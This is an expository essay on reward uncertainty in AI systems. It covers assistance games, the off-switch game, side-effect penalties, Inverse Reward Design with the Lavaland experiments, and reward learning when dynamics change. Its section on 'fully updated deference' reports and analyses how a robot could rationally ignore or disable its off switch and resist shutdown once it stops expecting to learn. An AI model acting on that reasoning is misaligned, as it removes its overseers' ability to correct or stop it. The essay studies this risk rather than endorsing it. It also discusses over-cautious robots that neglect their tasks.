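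How long the expected gain lasts depends on how much there is to learn. If a robot starts with a thousand equally likely rewards, its uncertainty is about ten bits, and the information it can expect to gain at each step, summed over its whole life, cannot exceed that. Cohen wrote that the expected gain along the path the agent actually follows goes to zero "pretty fast". Rohin Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited describes only the limit, not the speed, and Cohen replied that he believed the sum of the expected gains to be finite. If the sum is finite, the agent could still learn for a long time at the start, but it could not keep learning at the same rate forever.

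Residual ambiguity therefore can't work as a permanent safeguard. If the owner can settle a doubt, it gives the robot a reason to defer to her only until she does. A doubt she can't settle may last for good, but it never gives the robot a reason to defer.

A designer might try to get around this by making the robot treat good evidence as poor evidence, so that it stays unsure for longer than it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this option in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. The loss from exaggeration grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

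### New situations and new questions

The dilemma treats a doubt as one question that either has an answer or does not. But a household keeps changing, and a robot that has learned what to do with newspapers will eventually come across a drawing. The most promising way out of the dilemma is that the robot might keep deferring to its owner, even as each doubt disappears, if new questions that she can answer keep arising.

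Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain that new uncertainty about the reward might keep arising because a new environment can offer options that nobody saw in training. They also think it unrealistic to expect a robot to finish learning before it starts to act. People would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake, when it could learn this once someone wants the walls painted.

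The owner can therefore quickly settle a doubt that no newspaper could. The robot had no reason to ask about drawings until one lay on the table, and then asking had the best average score. On the weak reading of "no amount of data", the robot can become cautious again after a long period of confidence.

The result is a series of short spells of caution, which may become rare. Suppose that a new kind of object turns up on evening n with probability 1/n, and that each new object calls for one question. The robot can expect to ask about 7.5 questions in its first thousand evenings and only about 2.3 in the next nine thousand. It never stops asking for good, but an owner who relied on its questions would get one only about once in ten years over that later period.

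The spells also depend on how the robot's prior links one question to another, as it linked the study to the other rooms. If the prior treats the owner's wishes about drawings, letters and receipts as independent, each needs its own question, and the ten-bit limit does not apply because the total doubt has no upper limit. If the prior links them, a few early answers will settle later questions before they come up, and a robot that understands its owner better will usually ask her less. It will often be right not to ask, but if the link is wrong, it will skip the question that would have exposed the mistake.

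On the strong reading, new situations do not help resolve the robot's doubts. The owner who agrees to everything in the evening will agree to recycling the drawing, just as she agreed to clearing the jars, and her tiredness will explain both answers equally well. The robot will then be unsure about the drawing too, and it will still have no reason to ask.

The same difficulty arises when she is not tired but cannot foresee a plan's results. If a plan looks harmless to her under both rewards and turns out badly under one of them only years later, the robot learns nothing from her permission about which reward is true. New situations make the robot cautious again when they raise questions she can judge, provided that it recognises the situation as new and can ask before it does something irreversible.

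### Keeping options open for a later answer

A careful agent can also avoid irreversible steps, in case it later learns that they were wrong. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ask how much an agent that maximizes expected reward would do this by itself. In their version of the assistance game, the human reveals the whole true reward at a random time, and the agent can learn nothing about it before then.

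They prove that if the reward arrives with the same probability p at every step, the agent should behave until then as though it had the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

and the discount rate (1 − p)γ. E[R(s)] is the average of the candidate rewards in state s. V*(s) is the best total that the agent could collect from s onward if it knew which reward was true, and E again averages over the candidates. In other words, the agent trades off what looks good on average against its ability to serve whichever reward turns out to be right, and p sets the exchange rate.

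Say the robot finds a length of good cloth, and γ is 0.9. It can cut the cloth into dusters, which brings 1 point every evening from then on and rules out every other use. Or it can leave the cloth whole and make do with old rags. That brings 0.8 points an evening until the owner says what she wants the cloth for, and 2 points an evening afterwards. Cutting is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The value V of leaving the cloth whole satisfies

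V = 0.8 + 0.9 · [p · 20 + (1 − p) · V]

because 2 points an evening add up to 20. The solution is V = (0.8 + 18p)/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is above 10 only if p is greater than 0.2/9, or about 0.022.

| Chance per evening of learning the reward | Average wait in evenings | Cutting the cloth | Leaving it whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | 10 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 0.022 | 45 | 10 | 10.0 |
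| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 13.7 |

In every row, the robot is equally unsure what the owner wants done with the cloth, and only its chance of finding out differs. If that chance is zero, it cuts the cloth on the first evening. This matches the general theorem, where R′ is just the average reward when p is 0. Turner and colleagues also conclude that, for any pattern of delay, the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward as the expected time until correction goes to infinity.

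Unidentifiable rewards usually fall between the rows of this table, because the robot may expect to learn the equivalence class of the true reward but never which member of the class is right. Even after hearing from the owner, it would have to average over the class. Suppose it would then know roughly what she wanted, but not enough to choose the best use of the cloth, and so could get only 1.1 points an evening from it instead of 2. The break-even probability would rise from 0.022 to 0.22, so the robot would leave the cloth whole only if it expected to hear from her within about four and a half evenings. If knowing the class would bring it 1 point an evening or less, it would not leave the cloth whole at any value of p.

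Keeping options open can help an agent that is sure to learn its true reward later. Turner and colleagues tested *attainable utility preservation*, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly generated goals. In one small grid world, the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to a target. In another, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth. They scored each agent on 1,000 random rewards as though it learned the true one at step 10 of 20. The penalised agent did better than an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of the rewards in the crate world. In the other world it did better on 49 per cent, with a median difference close to zero. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the two results differ.

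Their theory also implies that the penalty's coefficient on lost options should be p/(1 − p) for an agent that learns its reward with probability p at each step. This is zero when p is zero, but a designer can set a higher coefficient by hand. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a hand-set weight to penalise individual actions that would reduce the agent's ability to satisfy rewards it still thinks possible. They apply the penalty when the agent picks its next action, not when it plans, so that it can begin an ambitious plan and pause just before the step it could not undo.

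A robot with a fixed penalty of this kind may keep protecting the cloth as long as the penalty stays in place, whatever it expects to learn. This caution would last, but it would come from the designer's setting. If p is really zero, the robot gives up 2 of its 10 points to preserve a choice that nobody will ever be able to make well.

### Staying switched on in order to learn

A robot may want to keep open the option of staying switched on. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might stop people from correcting it in order to preserve its own abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have turned this worry into an objection to Russell's whole proposal. They call it the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games,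 And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the owner decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then choose. MIRI objects that a capable machine would have such sources, since it could keep studying people whether or not they wanted it switched off.

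In the jar example, waiting was worth 5 because the robot got 10 if the owner wanted the shelf cleared and 0 if she switched it off. Suppose that washing and arranging the jars would be worth 6 to her if she collects them, and that the robot can find out which she wants by watching her for a day. If it ignores the switch, watches, and then does what she wants, its expected reward is half of 10 plus half of 6, which is 8. The robot is still uncertain about her preferences and still aims to satisfy them, but it no longer needs to be stoppable to learn them, as long as none of its candidate rewards counts resisting the switch as a serious harm in itself.

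Yudkowsky argues that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, which is the same condition Cohen gives. This can happen well before the machine is certain of anything. The machine can also foresee that moment. If it predicts that it will one day act on its own best estimate against people's wishes, it has a reason to protect itself now, while it is still unsure. Its deference may therefore end before its doubt is settled.

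Russell answers that the robot should treat "ignore the switch and keep observing" as one more action to propose. People might object, for instance if the robot were using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, and their objection would be evidence about what they want. So the robot should announce the plan and let them decide, unless it is already certain of their decision, in which case it is indifferent between asking and acting. This is a good answer when people know something the robot could not learn more easily in another way. With the numbers above, the owner's permission adds nothing if the robot would learn the same thing from a day of watching, and the robot loses 3 points on average by letting her switch it off.

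Russell's exception is also the case in which the doubt cannot be settled. The robot with the tired owner is certain that she will say yes but has no idea whether the jars should go. By Russell's account, it is indifferent between asking her and going ahead, so it will go ahead without asking if asking has even a slight downside.

### When the prior contains the truth

Much of the disagreement is about what the machine believes once it has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten explains MIRI's argument with the example of a machine that becomes certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Russell replied that this could happen only if somebody had given the machine a prior that assigned zero probability to every other wish. Even if the prior left out the true reward, he added, it might include one that differed by only 0.1 per cent. People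 would then get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, which is probably far more than they would manage by themselves.

Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to write a learning rule that would come that close. He expects that, under any rule people can state today, by the time more evidence was no longer worth collecting, the machine's average reward would still be far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten did not take a side, but suggested that the two differ on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

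Shah takes a position between them. In a comment on Cohen's post, he wrote that he did not find fully updated deference very compelling. He was worried about two problems that come earlier. It is hard to build a prior that is sure to include the true reward, and it is hard to interpret behaviour correctly, because the designer has to assume the probability of an observation given a reward. If both problems were solved, he would be content for the machine to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. "It would be aligned but not corrigible," he wrote. A *corrigible* machine accepts correction and shutdown, and Shah's point is that people would not need to correct a machine that already had the right goals.

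That conclusion needs one more condition when rewards are unidentifiable. The robot with the tired owner gives the truth a prior probability of one half, and it interprets her behaviour correctly, since she would say yes in either case. After any number of evenings, it still gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and clears the shelf. If she collects jars, she loses 8 points, and the robot would have had no reason to let her stop it. An agent can learn everything the data show and still be far from the reward it is supposed to serve, because Bayes' rule does not change the relative probabilities of rewards in the same equivalence class. Russell's 99.9 per cent holds only if learning brings the machine close to the true reward.

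Cohen saw that something like this was missing. He replied to Shah that the agent would already need a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops gaining much information, and suggested that this might depend on whether the optimal policy is identifiable. Shah thought that requirement too strong, since a household robot does not need to find the best possible cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

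Both points fit the results on unlimited demonstrations. In the kitchen where the robot learned, most kinds of data identify a good policy, so the robot can do little harm there if it no longer defers. After a distribution shift, the data may no longer identify one. If the owner's answers would not help either, the robot has no reason to stop and will act on its average over the reward functions it still considers possible.

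Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes the objection to be that uncertainty about the reward does not by itself keep a machine correctable after it has taken in all the evidence. The designer therefore still needs a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many people became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could produce such a procedure, either because the prior would be wrong or, as in this case, because the available data could not identify human values. They wanted protection against that failure, which uncertainty does not provide. Christiano sees some reason for optimism if the limit is a long way off, since a machine with plenty left to learn may still have reasons to defer during the years that matter.

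Some researchers have concluded that deference should not depend on doubt. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five objectives in strict order of importance. They are deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task reward, which has only a limited weight. The agent therefore does not give up deference for a better task score, and its deference does not depend on expecting to learn anything from the human.

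A robot built this way would keep waiting for its owner's permission long after it had stopped learning from her. Waiting would not help her on evenings when she was too tired to object, because she would say yes and the robot would clear the shelf of jars. But if she came down rested one morning and saw it reaching for the next shelf, she could still stop it.

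## A robot that meets lava for the first time

A robot can face the same kind of doubt when the designer writes the reward function herself instead of letting the robot infer it from her behaviour. She writes and tests it with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Their robot has no owner standing by with an off switch, so any caution has to come from how it plans.

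### What a written reward reveals

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

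Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward that Alice writes the *proxy*. In the simplest version, the robot counts the squares of each terrain on its route, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. Let w̃ be the weights in the proxy, w* the weights that express what Alice really wants, and φ(ξ) the terrain counts on a route ξ. The main assumption is that Alice tends to write proxies that make the robot behave well, by her own standards, in the training environment M̃:

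P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

E averages over the routes the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Suppose one proxy leads to a route worth 10 points to her and another to a route worth 8. She is about 7.4 times as likely to write the better proxy if β is 1, but only about 1.2 times as likely if β is 0.1.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for a candidate w:

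P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

φ̃ is the average of the terrain counts that Alice's proxy produces in training, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gives every route a high score would seem well supported whatever she wrote.

No route in the training environment contains lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). If the prior treats the terrain weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, just as it was for the locked study. Under this model, the robot could not count a lava weight of −100 as evidence even if Alice had chosen it deliberately as a precaution, because any other number would have led to the same routes in training.

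Z(w) is hard to compute, because each term requires the robot to plan a route under a different proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. *Sample-Z* plans under a limited number of randomly drawn weights, plus the candidate w itself, and adds up those terms. *MaxEnt-Z* replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

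This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would drive in training under the proxy, then infers the reward as if it had seen β demonstrations of that driving. Both approximations leave the lava weight undetermined because they use only routes through the training environment.

### Planning for the worst of ten samples

If a robot with this posterior maximises expected reward, it plans with the average weights and its uncertainty has no effect, as in the off-switch game with an uninformative owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw several sets of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They tried two versions of this rule.

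Per trajectory: choose the route ξ that maximises minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

Per step: choose the route ξ that maximises Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

The per-trajectory rule evaluates the whole route using the single set of weights that is worst for that route. The per-step rule picks the worst set separately for each square sₜ, which makes it more conservative.

Suppose the shortest route crosses one square of lava, and a detour around it loses 0.5 points. The robot's belief about the lava weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot is certain about everything else. An agent that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava, because the expected reward is 0 for crossing and −0.5 for the detour. An agent that plans for the worst of ten samples usually takes the detour, because the lowest of ten draws from this distribution averages about −1.54.

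| Samples | Average of the lowest | Chance of taking a detour that costs 0.5 | Chance of taking a detour that costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 2% |
| 2 | −0.56 | 52% | 5% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 97.5% | 21% |
| 100 | −2.51 | Almost 100% | 90% |

The number of samples therefore determines how much the robot will give up to avoid something unknown, and the designer chooses that number.

A million more lava-free maps would not change any figure in the table. The agent that takes the detour now will still take it after any amount of such data, even though it has nobody to ask and expects to learn nothing. Cohen's argument that caution depends on expected information gain applies to agents that maximise expected reward. This agent's designer has replaced that average with a worst case, so doubt that the data cannot resolve keeps the agent cautious.

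The two versions of the rule differ when a route contains more than one unfamiliar terrain. Suppose the short route crosses one square of lava and one of ice, and the robot's priors for the two are identical and independent. The per-step rule takes the lowest lava weight and the lowest ice weight, which add up to −3.08 on average. The per-trajectory rule has to take both weights from the same sample, and the lowest total is about −2.18. The per-step robot would usually take a detour that loses 2.5 points, while the per-trajectory robot would usually cross the lava and ice.

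In a preliminary comparison, the per-step rule was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because they approximated the posterior only roughly, with a set of samples. The per-step rule can keep the robot off both lava and ice if one sample assigns low reward to lava and another assigns low reward to ice, whereas the per-trajectory rule needs a single sample that assigns low reward to every unfamiliar terrain.

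### The Lavaland experiments

*Inverse Reward Design* tested the method in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid in which the robot moves up, down, left or right. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map was 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The paper compared robots that inferred a posterior with a robot that followed the proxy literally, by the share of runs in which each touched lava.

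In two of the four conditions, the robot could observe the terrain directly, and the experimenters drew the proxy at random. In one, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the other, it had two sensors that gave matching readings for every square in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A proxy that relied on the wrong sensor worked perfectly in training but then led the robot to the lava. Rewards based on either sensor fitted the proxy equally well, so a robot that planned for the worst case preferred the target that both sensors identified.

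The other two conditions were more realistic, since a designer who forgets about lava won't build a lava detector. The robot observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the hidden terrain. The simulated designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the *raw observations* condition, she used 1,000 examples of these three terrains to fit a linear rule that predicted the reward from the 50 numbers. In the *classifier features* condition, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned each label its reward.

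The robot that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst case avoided the lava in the conditions with direct indicators, and did much the same with raw observations. Many linear rules agree on dirt, grass and the target but differ on lava, so some of the sampled rules give lava a low score even though no feature identifies it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the shares of runs as bars without giving the numbers, so the experiment supports a comparison between methods better than an estimate of how often the robot would fail.

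All the methods did worse with classifier features. The classifier has to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, so when a map has several lava squares, there is a fair chance that at least one will be labelled as the target. The literal robot then heads for that square. Inference is also harder, because the robot plans its training routes on terrain that the classifier has already labelled. The inference method has to find a linear reward over the raw numbers that reproduces this behaviour, and also work out how uncertain that reward is. With raw observations the proxy is itself linear, so finding a reward that reproduces the behaviour is much easier.

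These results show that the method can work on small maps with simulated designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning rule by comparing its variants on the two conditions with direct indicators, so the results in those conditions may somewhat overstate how well the method works. They add that the prior must include a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward over those three numbers would express what Alice wants.

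### Gold and the choice of zero

The unknown terrain could also be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason it avoids lava. In the worked example, good and bad surprises are equally likely. The detour is better only if the lava weight is below −0.5, which has a probability of 31 per cent. Averaged over the prior, the cautious robot loses half a point each time it takes the detour.

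That may be acceptable if most unfamiliar things are dangerous, but then the prior should reflect this. If lava is bad enough on average under the prior, an agent that maximizes expected reward also takes the detour, just as it stayed out of the study.

A worst-case rule can also change its recommendation when the designer changes the zero point of a feature. Suppose she subtracts 1 from the lava count of every route, giving the short route a count of 0 and the detour −1. With a lava weight of w, crossing now scores 0 and the detour scores −w − 0.5. The difference is still w + 0.5, so an expected-reward agent still crosses. But the detour's worst score across ten samples is now about −2.04. The worst-case robot, which previously avoided the lava, now drives through it because crossing has become the option whose score does not depend on w.

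Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they tried three. The first gives the starting position a value of zero, so the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. The second gives the average terrain counts from training a value of zero, so the robot falls back on routes like those it took in training. The third compares each route with the total reward available on the map. The second worked best, probably because the test maps nearly always had a route that resembled the training routes. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. On a map where every route crosses something new, the robot could not fall back on a familiar route.

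Lazzati and Metelli measure the worst case by regret, which avoids the problem of the reference point by comparing each route with the best one under the same reward. In this example, using regret also removes the robot's caution. The lowest of ten lava weights is about −1.54 and the highest about +1.54, so crossing can score about 1.04 points below the detour, and the detour can score about 2.04 below crossing. A robot that minimises its largest regret therefore crosses the lava, because missing the gold counts as a loss. Regret would favour the detour if the prior's bad lava weights were much more extreme than its good ones.

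### Mud and other unfamiliar ground

Robots that navigate outdoors face a version of the lava problem. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) simulated a Warthog, a wheeled ground vehicle, in a village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of the village without mud. The robot then had to navigate areas with mud.

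The method gives each terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1 and computes a posterior over all 64 combinations. It then reduces the posterior to one fixed set of weights before the robot sets off, so the robot doesn't need to plan with several rewards while it drives. To do this, it measures the *entropy* of each terrain's weight on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all values equally likely). If the entropy reaches a threshold, the terrain receives the lowest allowed weight, −2. Otherwise it receives its posterior average.

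They compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a single reward. That baseline left the weight of mud at its starting value of 0, because nothing in the demonstrations changed it, and gave grass a weight of −0.304. It therefore preferred unknown mud to the grass that the driver had avoided. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

| Test route | Time in mud, Bayesian method | Time in mud, baseline | Path length, Bayesian method | Path length, baseline |
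|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 31% | 336 | 327 |
| 2 | 0% | 17% | 436 | 267 |
| 3 | 0% | 90% | 455 | 465 |

These figures are for a nearly uniform prior. An informed prior with a preference among the terrains reduced the time in mud on the first route to 6 per cent. Avoiding the mud made the second route 63 per cent longer but did not lengthen the third.

Ellis and colleagues attribute the low weight of mud to the robot's high uncertainty about it. But their rule assigns the lowest weight only when entropy reaches 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981. The robot therefore used the posterior average, −0.687, and an expected-reward agent with the same posterior would have driven the same way. Much of the result comes from the range of allowed weights, which averages −0.5, so undemonstrated terrain started well below asphalt, whose weight was 1. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would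 have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass.

More recent robots often penalise uncertainty by an amount the designer can adjust. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), a higher weight on uncertainty makes the planner replace risky paths with longer ones around uncertain ground. The tests included a real four-legged robot and an unfamiliar patch created by a board 5 centimetres high. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that unfamiliar ground and bad ground are related but distinct. The robot's map stores them in separate layers, so a designer can change the penalty for unfamiliarity without retraining the predictor. The robots in both projects are mainly unsure how the ground will affect them, whereas Alice's robot is unsure what she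 wants.

*TravSUITE* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to off-road driving and predicts a distribution of costs for each cell of the map. It can score a cell by its *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. A simple rule lowers the risk the vehicle accepts when it drives fast and raises it when it makes little progress. A vehicle that has stopped in front of an unknown patch will therefore become more and more willing to cross it. This is useful if the vehicle would otherwise get stuck, but its caution ends even though it has learned nothing about the patch.

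A neural network may also fail to represent the doubt at all. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* can learn a posterior over rewards directly from pixels, but training shapes that posterior only in the states that the data contain. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the expert did not visit, such as those from the robot's own attempts. Without such data, training does not ensure that the network will be suitably unsure about lava.

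### Asking the designer

If the designer is available, the robot can ask her what she thinks of lava. In the worked example, knowing the true weight before choosing a route raises an expected-reward agent's reward by about 0.2 points on average, so it too has reason to ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. Lazzati and Metelli give a more general test. They compute the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. If that loss is too large for the application, the designer has to provide more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

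Designers can give more feedback by writing several proxies. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment and combined these rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, this took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments, and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new ones. If even one environment contains lava, its proxy is evidence about the lava weight. But Ratner and colleagues plan with the posterior mean, which they note ignores the remaining uncertainty. Their robot would cross any terrain missing from all the training environments if the terrain's average weight was high enough.

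In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asks the designer to choose between reward functions. For example, Alice is testing a flight-booking agent. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid a night flight, but she forgets to include night flights in her proxy reward. The proxy correctly selects a 7-dollar nonstop flight, but this doesn't show whether she would prefer a cheap night flight to a more expensive day flight. The agent then offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One selects a 6-dollar night flight and the other an 8-dollar day flight. She chooses the second, and the agent learns that she dislikes flying at night.

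The agent selects the questions with the highest expected information gain. In simulations, even small random questions led to better choices in new environments than the original method did, after as few as five answers. By comparing bad options, the designer can therefore resolve some doubts that no good demonstration in the same environment would resolve. The method cannot help with lava, though. Mindermann and colleagues state that they cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, because none of the rewards offered to the designer would lead to a route that contains it.

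He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the robot choose the environment as well. Their simulated car had to merge into another lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The car proposed the traffic situation it expected to be most informative about the reward, and the designer revised the reward to suit that situation. With 14 robotics experts as designers, this led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than proposing random or obviously difficult situations. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. If a designer adds a new feature, the method recomputes the posterior from all her earlier proxies with that feature included. But the car can propose only situations from the set available during development, so it cannot propose one with lava if the set contains none. He and Dragan warn that it may fail unexpectedly if deployment is drastically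 different.

When lava does appear in a question, the answer reduces the robot's doubt, which makes a worst-case planner less cautious. Suppose each answer measures the lava weight with an error variance of 1, and the answers average 0, so lava turns out to be harmless. The robot's doubt then shrinks as in the earlier example of a learner that repeatedly measures an unknown average.

| Evidence about lava | Standard deviation | Worst of ten samples, on average | Usual choice when the detour costs 0.5 |
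|---|---|---|---|
| A million lava-free maps | 1.00 | −1.54 | Detour |
| 1 answer | 0.71 | −1.09 | Detour |
| 3 answers | 0.50 | −0.77 | Detour |
| 9 answers | 0.32 | −0.49 | About evenly balanced |
| 24 answers | 0.20 | −0.31 | Cross |

If the answers had averaged −3, the robot would keep taking the detour. An expected-reward agent would take it too, because by then both would have good evidence that lava is bad.

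Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined questions with cautious planning and measured how both developed. His robot moves on a 12-by-12 grid. It groups the environments it meets into batches, and a simulated designer answers the same question separately for each environment in a batch. He tried planning for the worst of 10 or 100 reward samples for each square, and planning for the average reward minus its variance. Subtracting the variance once worked best among the settings he tried. In the lava example, crossing would then score −1, so the robot would take the detour.

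At first, the cautious robot was very unsure of the reward and took safe routes, which protected it but earned much less than the best possible routes. This shortfall dropped abruptly once the designer had answered enough questions for the posterior to almost settle on the true reward. At the same point, a robot that maximised expected reward also began to choose optimally, so caution then added little protection.

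Caution can also prevent the robot from doing its job. Liampas describes robots that stay on safe squares and ignore their goal, which he calls *blindness to success*. He adds that if the penalty on variance is large enough, a robot might even choose an action known to be harmful over a useful one whose result is uncertain.

In another experiment, each of six batches introduced new features. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. While it was still very unsure, cautious planning cut the variance of its reward almost by half. The designer answers only after a batch is complete, so the robot meets each new kind of terrain before it can learn what she wants there. Until then, it relies on its planning rule to avoid that terrain.

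## A reward learned under one set of dynamics and used under another

The drawing, the locked study and the lava were all new to the robot. A learned reward can also fail simply because familiar things happen more or less often than before.

Suppose the owner switches on the kitchen radio every evening before she washes up. Half the time it plays music and half the time talk, and she can't change it while her hands are wet. Silence would be worth 0.5 points to her. Three rewards fit this habit. Under the *mild reward*, music scores 0 and talk scores 2. Under the *music reward* they score 10 and −8, and under the *talk reward* −8 and 10. Switching on the radio is worth 1 on average under all three, so the robot's probabilities for them never change, however many evenings it watches. The robot learns nothing more if she sometimes forgets the radio, because her chance of forgetting also depends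 only on that average.

Then the station changes its schedule and plays more music. The table shows the value of switching on the radio for a robot that thinks the three rewards are equally likely.

| Evenings with music | Mild reward | Music reward | Talk reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 52% | 0.96 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.93 | −0.8 |
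| 90% | 0.2 | 8.2 | −6.2 | 0.73 | −6.2 |

A worst-case agent chooses silence once music plays on more than about 53 per cent of evenings. An expected-reward agent switches the radio on however often music plays, because the average reward never falls to 0.5. This result depends on the agent's prior. If it gave the talk reward a probability of 40 per cent and the others 30 per cent each, the average at 90 per cent music would be 0.04, and it would choose silence too.

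The new schedule also gives the expected-reward agent a reason to ask. If the owner tells it which reward is right, it can switch on the radio for a music lover and leave it off otherwise, which is worth about 3.07 on average instead of 0.73. Under the old schedule, her answer was worth nothing. Both agents have to notice the change, though, because a robot that still believes in even odds will calculate a value of 1 under every reward and carry on as before.

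### Any value at all after the change

Skalse and colleagues call this freedom *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol s′ for the state that follows an action. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ only by redistribution under the dynamics τ₁ if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)]

where E averages over the next states s′ with the probabilities in τ₁. A reward can move points from one possible outcome to another as long as the average stays the same, and it can give any score to an outcome that never happens.

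They prove that this is enough to make the learned reward useless elsewhere. Take any true reward, any training dynamics τ₁ and any new dynamics τ₂, and write down any number you like for each state and action. Some redistribution of the true reward under τ₁ has exactly those numbers as its averages under τ₂, wherever the two dynamics differ. The proof comes down to solving two equations. If x is the score for music and y the score for talk, then

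0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.9x + 0.1y = L

has a solution for every L, because two different sets of probabilities can never be multiples of each other. To make switching on the radio worth 100 points under the new schedule, x has to be 124.75 and y −122.75.

The theorem covers every data source that a learner could compute from the long-run values of actions, including demonstrations by optimal and noisily rational people. It applies even to very small changes in dynamics, such as those between a simulator and the real machine. But it guarantees only that a misleading reward exists, and when the change is small, that reward must be extreme. If music rises to just 51 per cent, switching on the radio can be worth 100 only if the scores are 4,951 and −4,949. A robot whose prior limits every score to between −10 and 10 knows that switching on the radio is then worth between 0.82 and 1.18, so it has no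 reason to hesitate. The designer's prior therefore determines how large a change has to be before the doubt matters.

### Rewards that ignore the outcome

As Skalse and colleagues point out, the theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the successor state. If it can depend only on the state and the action, it can't be redistributed among successor states. Switching on the radio is then worth 1 point whatever comes out of it, even when the station plays music nine evenings in ten.

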